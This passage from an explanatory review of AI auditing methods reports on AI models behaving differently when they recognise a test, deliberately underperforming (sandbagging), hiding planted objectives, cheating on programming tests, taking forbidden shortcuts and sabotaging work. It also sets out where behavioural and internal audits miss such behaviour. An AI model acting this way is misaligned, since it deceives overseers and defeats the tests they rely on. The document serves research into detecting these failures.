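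A model could find it difficult to conceal an aim across many kinds of task without a single slip, so a probability of 5% for perfect concealment may be far too high. But this is an assumption about the model, and the clean record doesn't support it. Cryptographic theory also shows that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant certain behaviours in a model that no feasible number of queries would find.

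### When a model recognises the test

The figure of 0.9 might be accurate for real use but wrong for tests, because a model that recognises when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, can behave differently in tests. In that case, the rule of three limits only the failure rate in tests.

If a model recognises a fraction *a* of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the remaining (1 − *a*)*n* tests are informative, and the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). For a model that recognises 80% of three million tests, the limit is one in 200,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no upper limit. Even the figure of one in 200,000 may be too optimistic, because tests for the most dangerous behaviour could be the easiest to recognise, which would leave mostly mild tests among the informative ones.

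Current models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether records came from evaluations (413 records) or real use (333). Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The ratings partly reflect style, since about 11% of their variation was accounted for by which model had written the replies in the real-use records. The study also measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, and a model that can do so may not consider the question during a test.

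Some models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. Such mentions give a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may recognise one without saying so.

Reported evaluation awareness is higher in the newest models than in earlier models from the same companies. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic looked for awareness of testing in the model's internal activity as well as in its text. A judge scored each record of an automated audit from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records scored 6 or more, against 36% for Opus 5.5,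 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An auditor with only behavioural access could not have made this measurement. OpenAI also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a system card (the safety document published with a model) quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway would cause no statistical problem. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that awareness and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites similar work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when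 they say they are being tested.

More recent evidence points the other way for at least one model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result is correct, a tester who made the purpose of the test obvious would have underestimated Fable 5.2's shortcut rate almost fivefold.

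Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how six models behaved in a safety test called "respecting warnings" and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

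The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was measuring. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, which would make ignoring the warning the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the real situations only roughly matched the test and that six models are a small sample. Still, an auditor cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one. The auditor has to find out for each test whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

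*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluations were unreliable.

Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with records of real use, a method that does not depend on the model mistaking a test for reality. But those records exist only after people have started using the model, and outsiders seldom have them. Replaying old conversations cannot fully replace them. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may notice that the scenario is artificial if the simulated replies from software tools contain inconsistencies.

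### Testing for a narrow capability

Some negative claims are much easier to support than "this model has no hidden objective". Seth and Sankarapu doubt that behavioural evidence can establish the absence of hidden aims, but they accept that it is often adequate for showing narrow limits on capability. If the claim is that a model cannot complete a specified laboratory plan, the tester knows what to try and what would count as success. A hidden objective, however, could appear in any task and take a form nobody has thought of.

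One current example is Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the company's second biological-risk threshold. In one exercise, participants used the model on demanding scenarios. Thirteen of the 16 people working on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic never said what score would have crossed the threshold. Such a test measures progress well, but without a cutoff fixed in advance, no result clearly counts as a failure.

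The conclusion also assumes that the testers saw the best the model can do. They may lack skills or tools that later users will have, and the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can fake failure at a hard task more easily than success, so a low score is good evidence of a limit only if the testers have some reason to think the model wasn't sandbagging.

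### Training the model to reveal an ability

Further training can provide such a reason. To check whether a model is concealing an ability, a developer can train it on examples of the task done well, or reward it for better results, and see whether its performance jumps. A large jump after a little training suggests that the ability was already there. Jones and colleagues mention this approach among the alternatives to their own. They warn that searching hard for a behaviour can turn up one that is too rare to matter in practice, or miss one because the search covered the wrong places or ended too soon.

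The method assumes that the examples are good enough to draw out the hidden ability, that the training is too brief to teach the ability from scratch, and that the model cannot resist the training. It is also better suited to testing for abilities than for aims. If a model writes convincing lies after training, this shows that it can lie, but is little evidence of whether it would have done so otherwise. An auditor with only behavioural access also has to ask the developer to carry out the training.

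### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues predict how risky the worst query will be in a set much larger than the one they test. A test normally records whether a model's response to a query was bad. They instead estimate the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it will show the behaviour. A query that gets a refusal 9,999 times out of 10,000 would usually pass an ordinary test, but this method uses its small chance of a bad response to help make the prediction.

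The prediction relies on a pattern in which, each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the riskiest query's probability of eliciting the behaviour tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries elicits the behaviour about once in nine million responses, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so about once in 3,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −16 and −8, so the logarithm has halved. If it continues to halve, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will elicit the behaviour about one time in 55, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in seven. A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably not have seen the behaviour.

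Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in a test set. They tried the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do in a real task.

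Most of these experiments used the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, which counts as partial internal access. A tester who sees only text has to repeat each query many times. Jones and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. They forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

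Forecasting needs far fewer queries than the rule of three, but it assumes that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues checked the trend only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, though they expect it to extend further. They also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that users don't adapt their attempts to the model's answers, as real attackers do. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test violates the assumption that test conditions match deployment, even if the queries are worded identically. If only one exact code triggers a behaviour, every wrong code has an elicitation probability of zero, so there are no near misses to forecast from.

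## What have audits of models with planted properties found?

When researchers plant a hidden property in a language model, auditors who use only inputs and outputs often find it as reliably as auditors who also look inside the model, and sometimes more reliably. But success depends heavily on how the researchers planted the property, so the results are a poor guide to how often an audit would find a hidden objective that arose in ordinary training.

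Planting a property makes it possible to score an audit. If auditors find no hidden objective in a commercial model, nobody can be sure whether it has none or the auditors missed it. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a property, and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. The organisers then compare the auditors' conclusions with the truth. If the organisers include some harmless models, they can also count false alarms.

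### A hidden objective and four teams

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential auditing game in which four teams of human auditors tried to find an objective planted in a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this objective as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal the objective. Three of the four teams found it.

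That score alone doesn't show what kind of access an auditor needs. If the training data contained documents about the objective, an auditor could find them with a word search without examining the model. A team with both the data and the weights could have succeeded because of either one. To measure what the weights add, researchers have to compare auditors who differ only in their access to the weights.

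Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know what was planted in the model, so researchers have started using language models as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench compares auditing tools on a larger set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

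The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour or by a stricter method that also penalised answers that confessed. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, this produced 56 models. Before the training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts. The stricter method reduced this to about 2%.

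The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. Three of these tools work as follows:

- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion drops the conversation format and has the model continue a piece of plain text.

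All three are behavioural, but many chat services don't offer them, so an outside auditor might need the developer's help. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested versions with a helper, a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. After each investigation, the auditor made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access | Success rate |
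|---|---|---|
| None | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | Behavioural | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Internal | 22.3% |

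The three most successful tools were all behavioural. The five internal tools helped with some models and made results worse with others.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From demonstrations | Imitation | Almost none |
| From documents | Imitation and penalties | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
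| From demonstrations | Imitation and penalties | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

These averages slightly understate how well the better internal tools did because they include the honesty tool, which often made models report faults they didn't have and gave the auditor false leads. The other four tools average about 51% on the first group of models, still far below the 86.6% reached by text completion with a helper.

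For one behaviour, scepticism about laws to regulate AI, internal and behavioural tools worked about equally well. In the version that learned the behaviour from documents and learned to hide it by imitation, ordinary conversation revealed it in one of 16 attempts. A tool that translates activations into plain language raised this to 14, while prefilling and text completion, each with a helper, both raised it to 15. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. User sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, exposed that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when used with a helper, depending on how the model had learned it. In these messages the model often claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the idea of testing how it treated people who work there.

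### Evidence and the skill to use it

The results depend partly on what a particular auditor managed to do with each tool in a limited time. The behavioural tools' better results don't mean that outputs contain more information than the weights, because anyone with the weights can run the model and carry out every behavioural test.

Haiku often used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the investigations where it had text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool. When it had Petri's results, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted a habit of cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. An internal tool pointed towards competitive programming, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might learn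 more from the same evidence, which could change the ranking of the tools.

A clean audit would leave considerable doubt even if it matched the best result. The best tool missed 42% of planted behaviours. Suppose an audit missed hidden objectives at the same rate and never raised a false alarm. If the auditor started with a 10% probability that a model had a hidden objective, a clean result would reduce it only to about 4.5%. For the hardest group of models, those that learned from demonstrations and were penalised for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. A clean result from an audit with that success rate would reduce the probability only to about 8%.

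An actual audit could be even less reliable, because the auditor in AuditBench knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. The success rates also don't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model without one, since no such models were tested.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of access on a narrower task. They trained models to use a piece of information while refusing to disclose it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an instruction hidden in code, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman or, in another version, a man. A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret from a single exchange and the results of one method.

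When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Almost every method failed to reveal the secret word. Internal methods helped with the other two secrets, but less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may then contain little trace of the secret.

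Internal methods were more useful when the model was answering ordinary questions that required the secret. The researchers also took the same readings from the original models, which had not learned any secrets. Those readings didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This is good evidence that the useful information came from the planted secret and not from the auditor's guesswork.

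The experiment doesn't show that an auditor needs any of these methods. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a person or a capable language model might discover the secrets through a longer conversation.

### Audits that include innocent models

An auditor who flags every model will catch every harmful one, so a realistic auditing game should also include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used two harmless models and three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were harmless then had two hours to judge them, and classified all five correctly.

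The automated agent's reports and scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded damning behaviour by the other two, but left it out when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, which made them easier to catch. But the two harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases, so the saboteurs stood out less than they would in a normal audit. The test also covered only five models, and tossing a coin for each would get all five right one time in 32.

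Auditors did much worse when the team that trained the models tried to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations trained some models to underperform on purpose. It also gave harmless models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to attract suspicion. The auditors could not reliably tell the two kinds apart with either behavioural or internal methods. Behavioural methods produced many false alarms. Probes were more informative, but the odd habits distorted their results too.

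### Do planted properties resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a property by briefly training a model on one subject, which can leave a trace that ordinary training would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in 33 models trained this way, some by other researchers and some by themselves. They recorded each model's activations on the first few tokens of random web text, subtracted the activations of the same model before the extra training, and averaged the differences over 10,000 texts.

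The average difference revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had come to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about coffee for cat lovers.

A language-model auditor given these results and five chances to question each model identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best auditor without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. This is the largest advantage for internal access in any of these comparisons, but most of it probably comes from the narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every ten on the planted subject, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no auditor's average grade was above 2 out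 of 5, the grade for identifying only the general topic. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem. In an early draft, they trained the secret-word model without unrelated conversations, and internal methods worked unrealistically well on it. They later added ten times as much unrelated material as material about the secret, and their final results come from models trained on this mix.

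Planting a property can also make it easier to find with behavioural tools. Text completion with a helper worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because they were producing the same kind of text. A hidden objective that emerged as a side effect of training might have no documents describing it, so auditors shouldn't expect the method to work as well.

However, some planted properties may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that direct training can make a model underperform without reasoning about it, so auditors cannot detect the underperformance from the model's written reasoning. A model that developed the habit by accident might reveal its plans. On the other hand, a model with its own reasons to hide might recognise an audit and behave well throughout, which the planted models did not learn to do.

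If a tool misses a property that researchers planted in one of these games, an auditor can't rely on it to find every hidden property. But a tool that does find the property may have succeeded only because of how the researchers planted it.

### Modules that do nothing

An audit can avoid this problem by looking for faults that nobody planted. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI system that adds 25 modules to a language model. The modules have names such as "theory of mind", "causal reasoning" and "least-action planner", which the system's documentation presents as capabilities.

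Language-model agents read the source code and answered four questions about each module:

- What does it compute?
- Is this a real algorithm, a table of fixed rules, a placeholder or something else?
- Does the result reach any output?
- Does the module have side effects?

None of the 25 modules affected the system's decisions. A result counted as reaching an output only if it could change what the system did or returned. In 18 modules, the computed value never reached any output. Four others contributed only decoration or unused data, such as a label at the start of a reply. Two did some real computation, but the system discarded the result or reported success without doing anything. The remaining module sent a request to the language model and did not use seven results it had just computed.

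Each module is a structural component, since an engineer can point to its code. By Cummins's definition, though, a module doesn't have the function its name suggests if it contributes nothing to what the system can do. One module is named after global workspace theory, which holds that processes in the mind compete to place information in a shared workspace, where the other processes can use it. When the researchers gave the module 200 different sets of contents, it returned the same score every time.

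### How a working system hides an idle part

The system can still give good answers because the language model can write them without the modules. If a planning module works out a route but the program sends only the user's question to the language model, the answer will be the same whether the route is good or bad. Similarly, one unit in the adding network B from earlier holds a number that has no effect on the output.

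Common software checks can miss the fault too. A record of which code runs may show that the module runs every time, and a map of the connections may show that it is connected, but neither shows whether changing the module's result changes the output. An auditor who can't alter that result can't test this directly, but may be able to find out by reading the code. Reading the code requires documentary access, but not a behavioural study of the whole system or access to the language model's weights.

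An idle module can still affect behaviour by accident. One module, supposedly a form of memory, resets the random-number generator that the whole system shares, which changes the random choices other modules make. If an auditor removed this module, the system might behave differently, even though the module's memory had never contributed to an answer.

### Predictions and repairs

Nobody had planted these faults, so Chen and colleagues had no list of right answers. Instead, they made predictions and tested them in experiments on 11 of the modules and one from a second system. They wrote down 61 criteria before collecting the data. The experiments confirmed 53, refuted five and partly supported two, and one was worded too ambiguously to judge. The researchers acknowledge that most of the faults were visible in the code, so the high success rate mainly shows that they had understood the code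 correctly.

They also repaired two modules to check that the audit could distinguish a broken mechanism from one that didn't exist. The planner originally solved one of 36 test problems. It solved 23 after the researchers fixed four defects, and all 36 after they fixed a fifth. They had predicted that the first round of repairs would be enough, which was one of the five refuted predictions. The planner therefore had a workable method that faults in the surrounding code had disabled. The causal-reasoning module had nothing comparable to repair, because nobody had written the operations that causal reasoning requires.

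The researchers wrote the 36 problems themselves, and the problems test the planner rather than the whole system. A perfect score doesn't mean that users would get better plans.

The module from the second system calculates a version of φ, the measure of integrated information. It should score random noise near zero, but it gave noise scores between 0.42 and 0.46 and classified it as an integrated system. The program included a statistical check that correctly rejected noise when the researchers ran it separately, but the live program never used the check because an entry was missing from a list. The auditors could detect the fault from inputs and outputs alone because they could run the module by itself on an input with a known answer, but they needed the code to find the cause.

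Chen and colleagues studied one main system and don't claim that it is typical. Language-model agents made the initial judgments, and nobody measured whether a second set of agents would have agreed. The experiments contradicted none of the judgments they tested, but the judgments about the other 14 modules are based only on reading the code. A program outside the published code could also use a module that appears idle, although the researchers found no sign of such a program.

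## Do neuroscience's methods explain a machine that is already understood?

Two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to an old computer chip and found many patterns, but they did not discover how the chip computes. Their result matters to auditors because many tools for looking inside neural networks have counterparts in neuroscience. Ablation, for example, resembles the study of brain damage, and probing resembles working out from a brain scan what a person is looking at. Engineers know the full explanation that such tools should find for the chip, but nobody knows it for a brain or a large network.

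### A chip in place of an animal

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game system. An earlier project had stripped the casing off several chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

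The researchers used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing, so they mostly observed the chip starting the games.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by sending numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether each method led towards this description.

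### What the analyses found

In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by holding it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) Transistors do small jobs that many programs need, such as helping to add two digits. If a transistor helps to carry a digit, disabling it might stop only the game that needs that carry before its first frame. Someone who knew nothing else about the chip might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

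Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots how often it fires against some feature of what the animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and plotted the firing rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but the researchers knew that none of the five they plotted was directly related to brightness. The tuning probably appeared because both the transistors' activity and the brightness changed from one stage of the game to the next.

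Trained networks can mislead researchers in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that how strongly a unit responds to one kind of input over others can be a poor guide to its importance for the task. It also cites a study in which changing units with a recognisable meaning did alter a network's behaviour, so researchers have to test each case.

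Other analyses of the chip looked at many transistors together:

- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- **Correlations.** Most pairs of transistors seemed almost independent. Yet a model that treated 64 of them as independent failed badly at predicting how often many switched on together. Neuroscientists have seen the same combination in nerve cells and taken it as a clue to how the cells interact.
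- **Averaged activity.** Activity averaged over small areas showed rhythms that resembled brain waves. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products that reveal little about the flow of information.
- **Dimensionality reduction.** This method looked for six patterns over time that could be mixed to approximate the activity of every transistor. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

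The clock and the read-write signal are real parts of the design. But the researchers recognised them only by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. They had also chosen the number of patterns by hand, settling on six because that gave the most interpretable results.

### Why the design stayed hidden

None of these analyses tested for an operation such as addition. A simple adder takes two binary digits and produces a sum digit, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and a carry digit, which is 1 if both are. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could try all four input combinations and check the outputs. A tuning curve for brightness can't test for an adder, because it relates a transistor to brightness, which is several steps away from what the transistor does.

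The choice of behaviours made the problem worse. Each game mixes many operations, so a failure to start is weak evidence about which operation went wrong. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled the chip's program, for instance by making it repeat a single calculation. They also admit that better theories would have helped, since they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them.

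*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) puts most of the blame on this last point, arguing that the study had enough data but no prior theory of which structures play which roles. This is a fair criticism of the analyses, but it is little help to someone studying a trained network. The chip's designers could tell a researcher to look for adders, but nobody has a design that lists the parts a network formed in training.

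### Is a chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some audience members told him he was attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports a fuller reply from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip, whereas the brain evolved over millions of years. The brain has many back-up circuits and can respond differently each time to the same situation. It also has no separate software, because learning changes the connections themselves.

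Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from processors to brains requires care, but they point out that several differences ought to make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor instead of hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can reach every part of it.

Sejnowski's point about software weakens the lesion result. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in the program in the game's memory, which the experimenters never damaged. They were looking for parts specific to one game in a processor built to run any game. A language model is more like a brain in this respect, because training stores its skills in the weights, and disabling some of its parts can remove one skill and spare others. The tuning result is harder to dismiss, because two quantities can change together because of a third in a chip, a brain or a network, wherever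 the program is stored.

### A dead fish and a random network

Researchers can also test a method on a system that has no relevant mechanism, to see whether the method still finds one. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions, as they would with a human volunteer. A type of analysis common at the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

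The mistake was not correcting for the number of tests. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing by accident, about 500 will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of these voxels would have only a five-in-a-million chance of passing.

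*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for interpreting AI have a similar problem. It collects reports of plausible findings in untrained networks, whose weights are random. These findings came from methods including probes, searches for circuits, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Even methods based on causal abstraction, which looks for a simpler algorithm that responds to interventions as the network does, have produced explanations of random networks.

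Correcting for the number of tests is not always enough, because some of these findings are far too strong to be accidents of sampling. A random network transforms its input but preserves much of the information in it. Suppose a network gives every word an arbitrary list of numbers and averages the lists over a film review. A probe could still learn that the list for "dreadful" tends to occur in bad reviews, and so predict the reviewer's opinion better than chance, although the network had computed nothing about opinions.

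The appropriate comparison is therefore with random networks of the same design, and not with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to *B* randomised copies and counts how many, *k*, score at least as well as the trained network. The *p*-value, which measures how surprising the trained network's score would be if training made no difference, is:

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to three sets of probes:

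- **Opinions in film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, easily beat guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed a trend in the right direction.
- **Parts of speech.** When probes had to identify nouns, verbs and so on, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Places on a map.** Probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers that the model assigns to each token before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance.

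The last result matters for claims about world models. A probe can recover a map from a late layer even when most of the map was already present in the model's vocabulary, so recovering it doesn't show that the model computed it there. The model learned that information in training, but in that case the layers in between added little to it.

Different controls answer different questions.

| Control | Question it helps to answer |
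|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Would an untrained network give the same result? |
| Randomise the layers but keep the vocabulary | Was the information there before the first layer? |
| Randomise one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Shuffle the labels that the probe learns from | Would the probe appear to succeed with meaningless labels? |
| Use a copy from partway through training | Had the structure already formed by then? |

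Most of these controls take little compute, and several need at most one extra run of the model. But they all require access to the model's internals, so an auditor without it would have to ask the developer for the results.

### Two explanations that both fit

A finding can pass all these controls even though other explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, *A* and *B*. It outputs 1 if either part holds 1, so the output always equals *X*. If a researcher switches off everything except *A*, the output is still right, which suggests that *A* is the circuit. The same test on *B* suggests that *B* is the circuit. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help, because the two are the same size.

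An interchange intervention distinguishes between the explanations in this case. If *X* is 0 and the researcher gives *A* the value it would have had for an input of 1, the output changes to 1, whereas the explanation that mentions only *B* predicts 0. Doing the same to *B* refutes the explanation that mentions only *A*, which leaves the one that includes both. But in a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that still fits, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one.

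### Comparing patterns of similarity

Neuroscientists often want to compare systems whose parts don't match, such as a monkey's brain and an artificial network that recognises pictures. Representational similarity analysis does this in three steps:

1. Show both systems the same inputs and record each one's activity.
2. Within each system, calculate how similar its activity is for every pair of inputs, and put the results in a table.
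3. Measure how closely the two tables agree.

If each system responds similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a truck, their tables will agree on these inputs, even if one system has neurons and the other has units. This agreement alone does not show that the systems process the pictures in the same way.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that the inference can fail in both directions. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, such as the two adding networks described earlier. In those networks, the similarity between the activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), calculated by multiplying matching activations and adding up the products, is 0 in network A and 1 in network B. For a given task, they worked out the full set of weights that give the best possible performance, and found that most of this set allows almost any pattern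 of similarity. In one task, a network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solved the task perfectly but made the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points, so the table of similarities contained no information about the hierarchy.

Two networks can also have identical tables and behave differently, because the weights after the hidden layer can change without affecting its activations. In principle, two models could have the same hidden activations, but one could refuse the requests it represents as harmful while the other complies with them.

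### What noise forces a network to do

Training often produces patterns that do reflect the task, and Braun and colleagues asked what could explain this. Good performance on new data doesn't, since networks with arbitrary patterns can achieve it too. Nor does robustness to noise in the inputs. As before, let *W* be the weights into the hidden layer and *V* the weights out of it. The expected error that input noise adds is proportional to:

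‖*VW*‖²

Here ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Only the product *VW* matters, and many different hidden layers give the same product.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. If *X* contains all the training inputs, the activations are *WX*, and with suitable scaling the expected error grows with:

‖*WX*‖² + ‖*V*‖²

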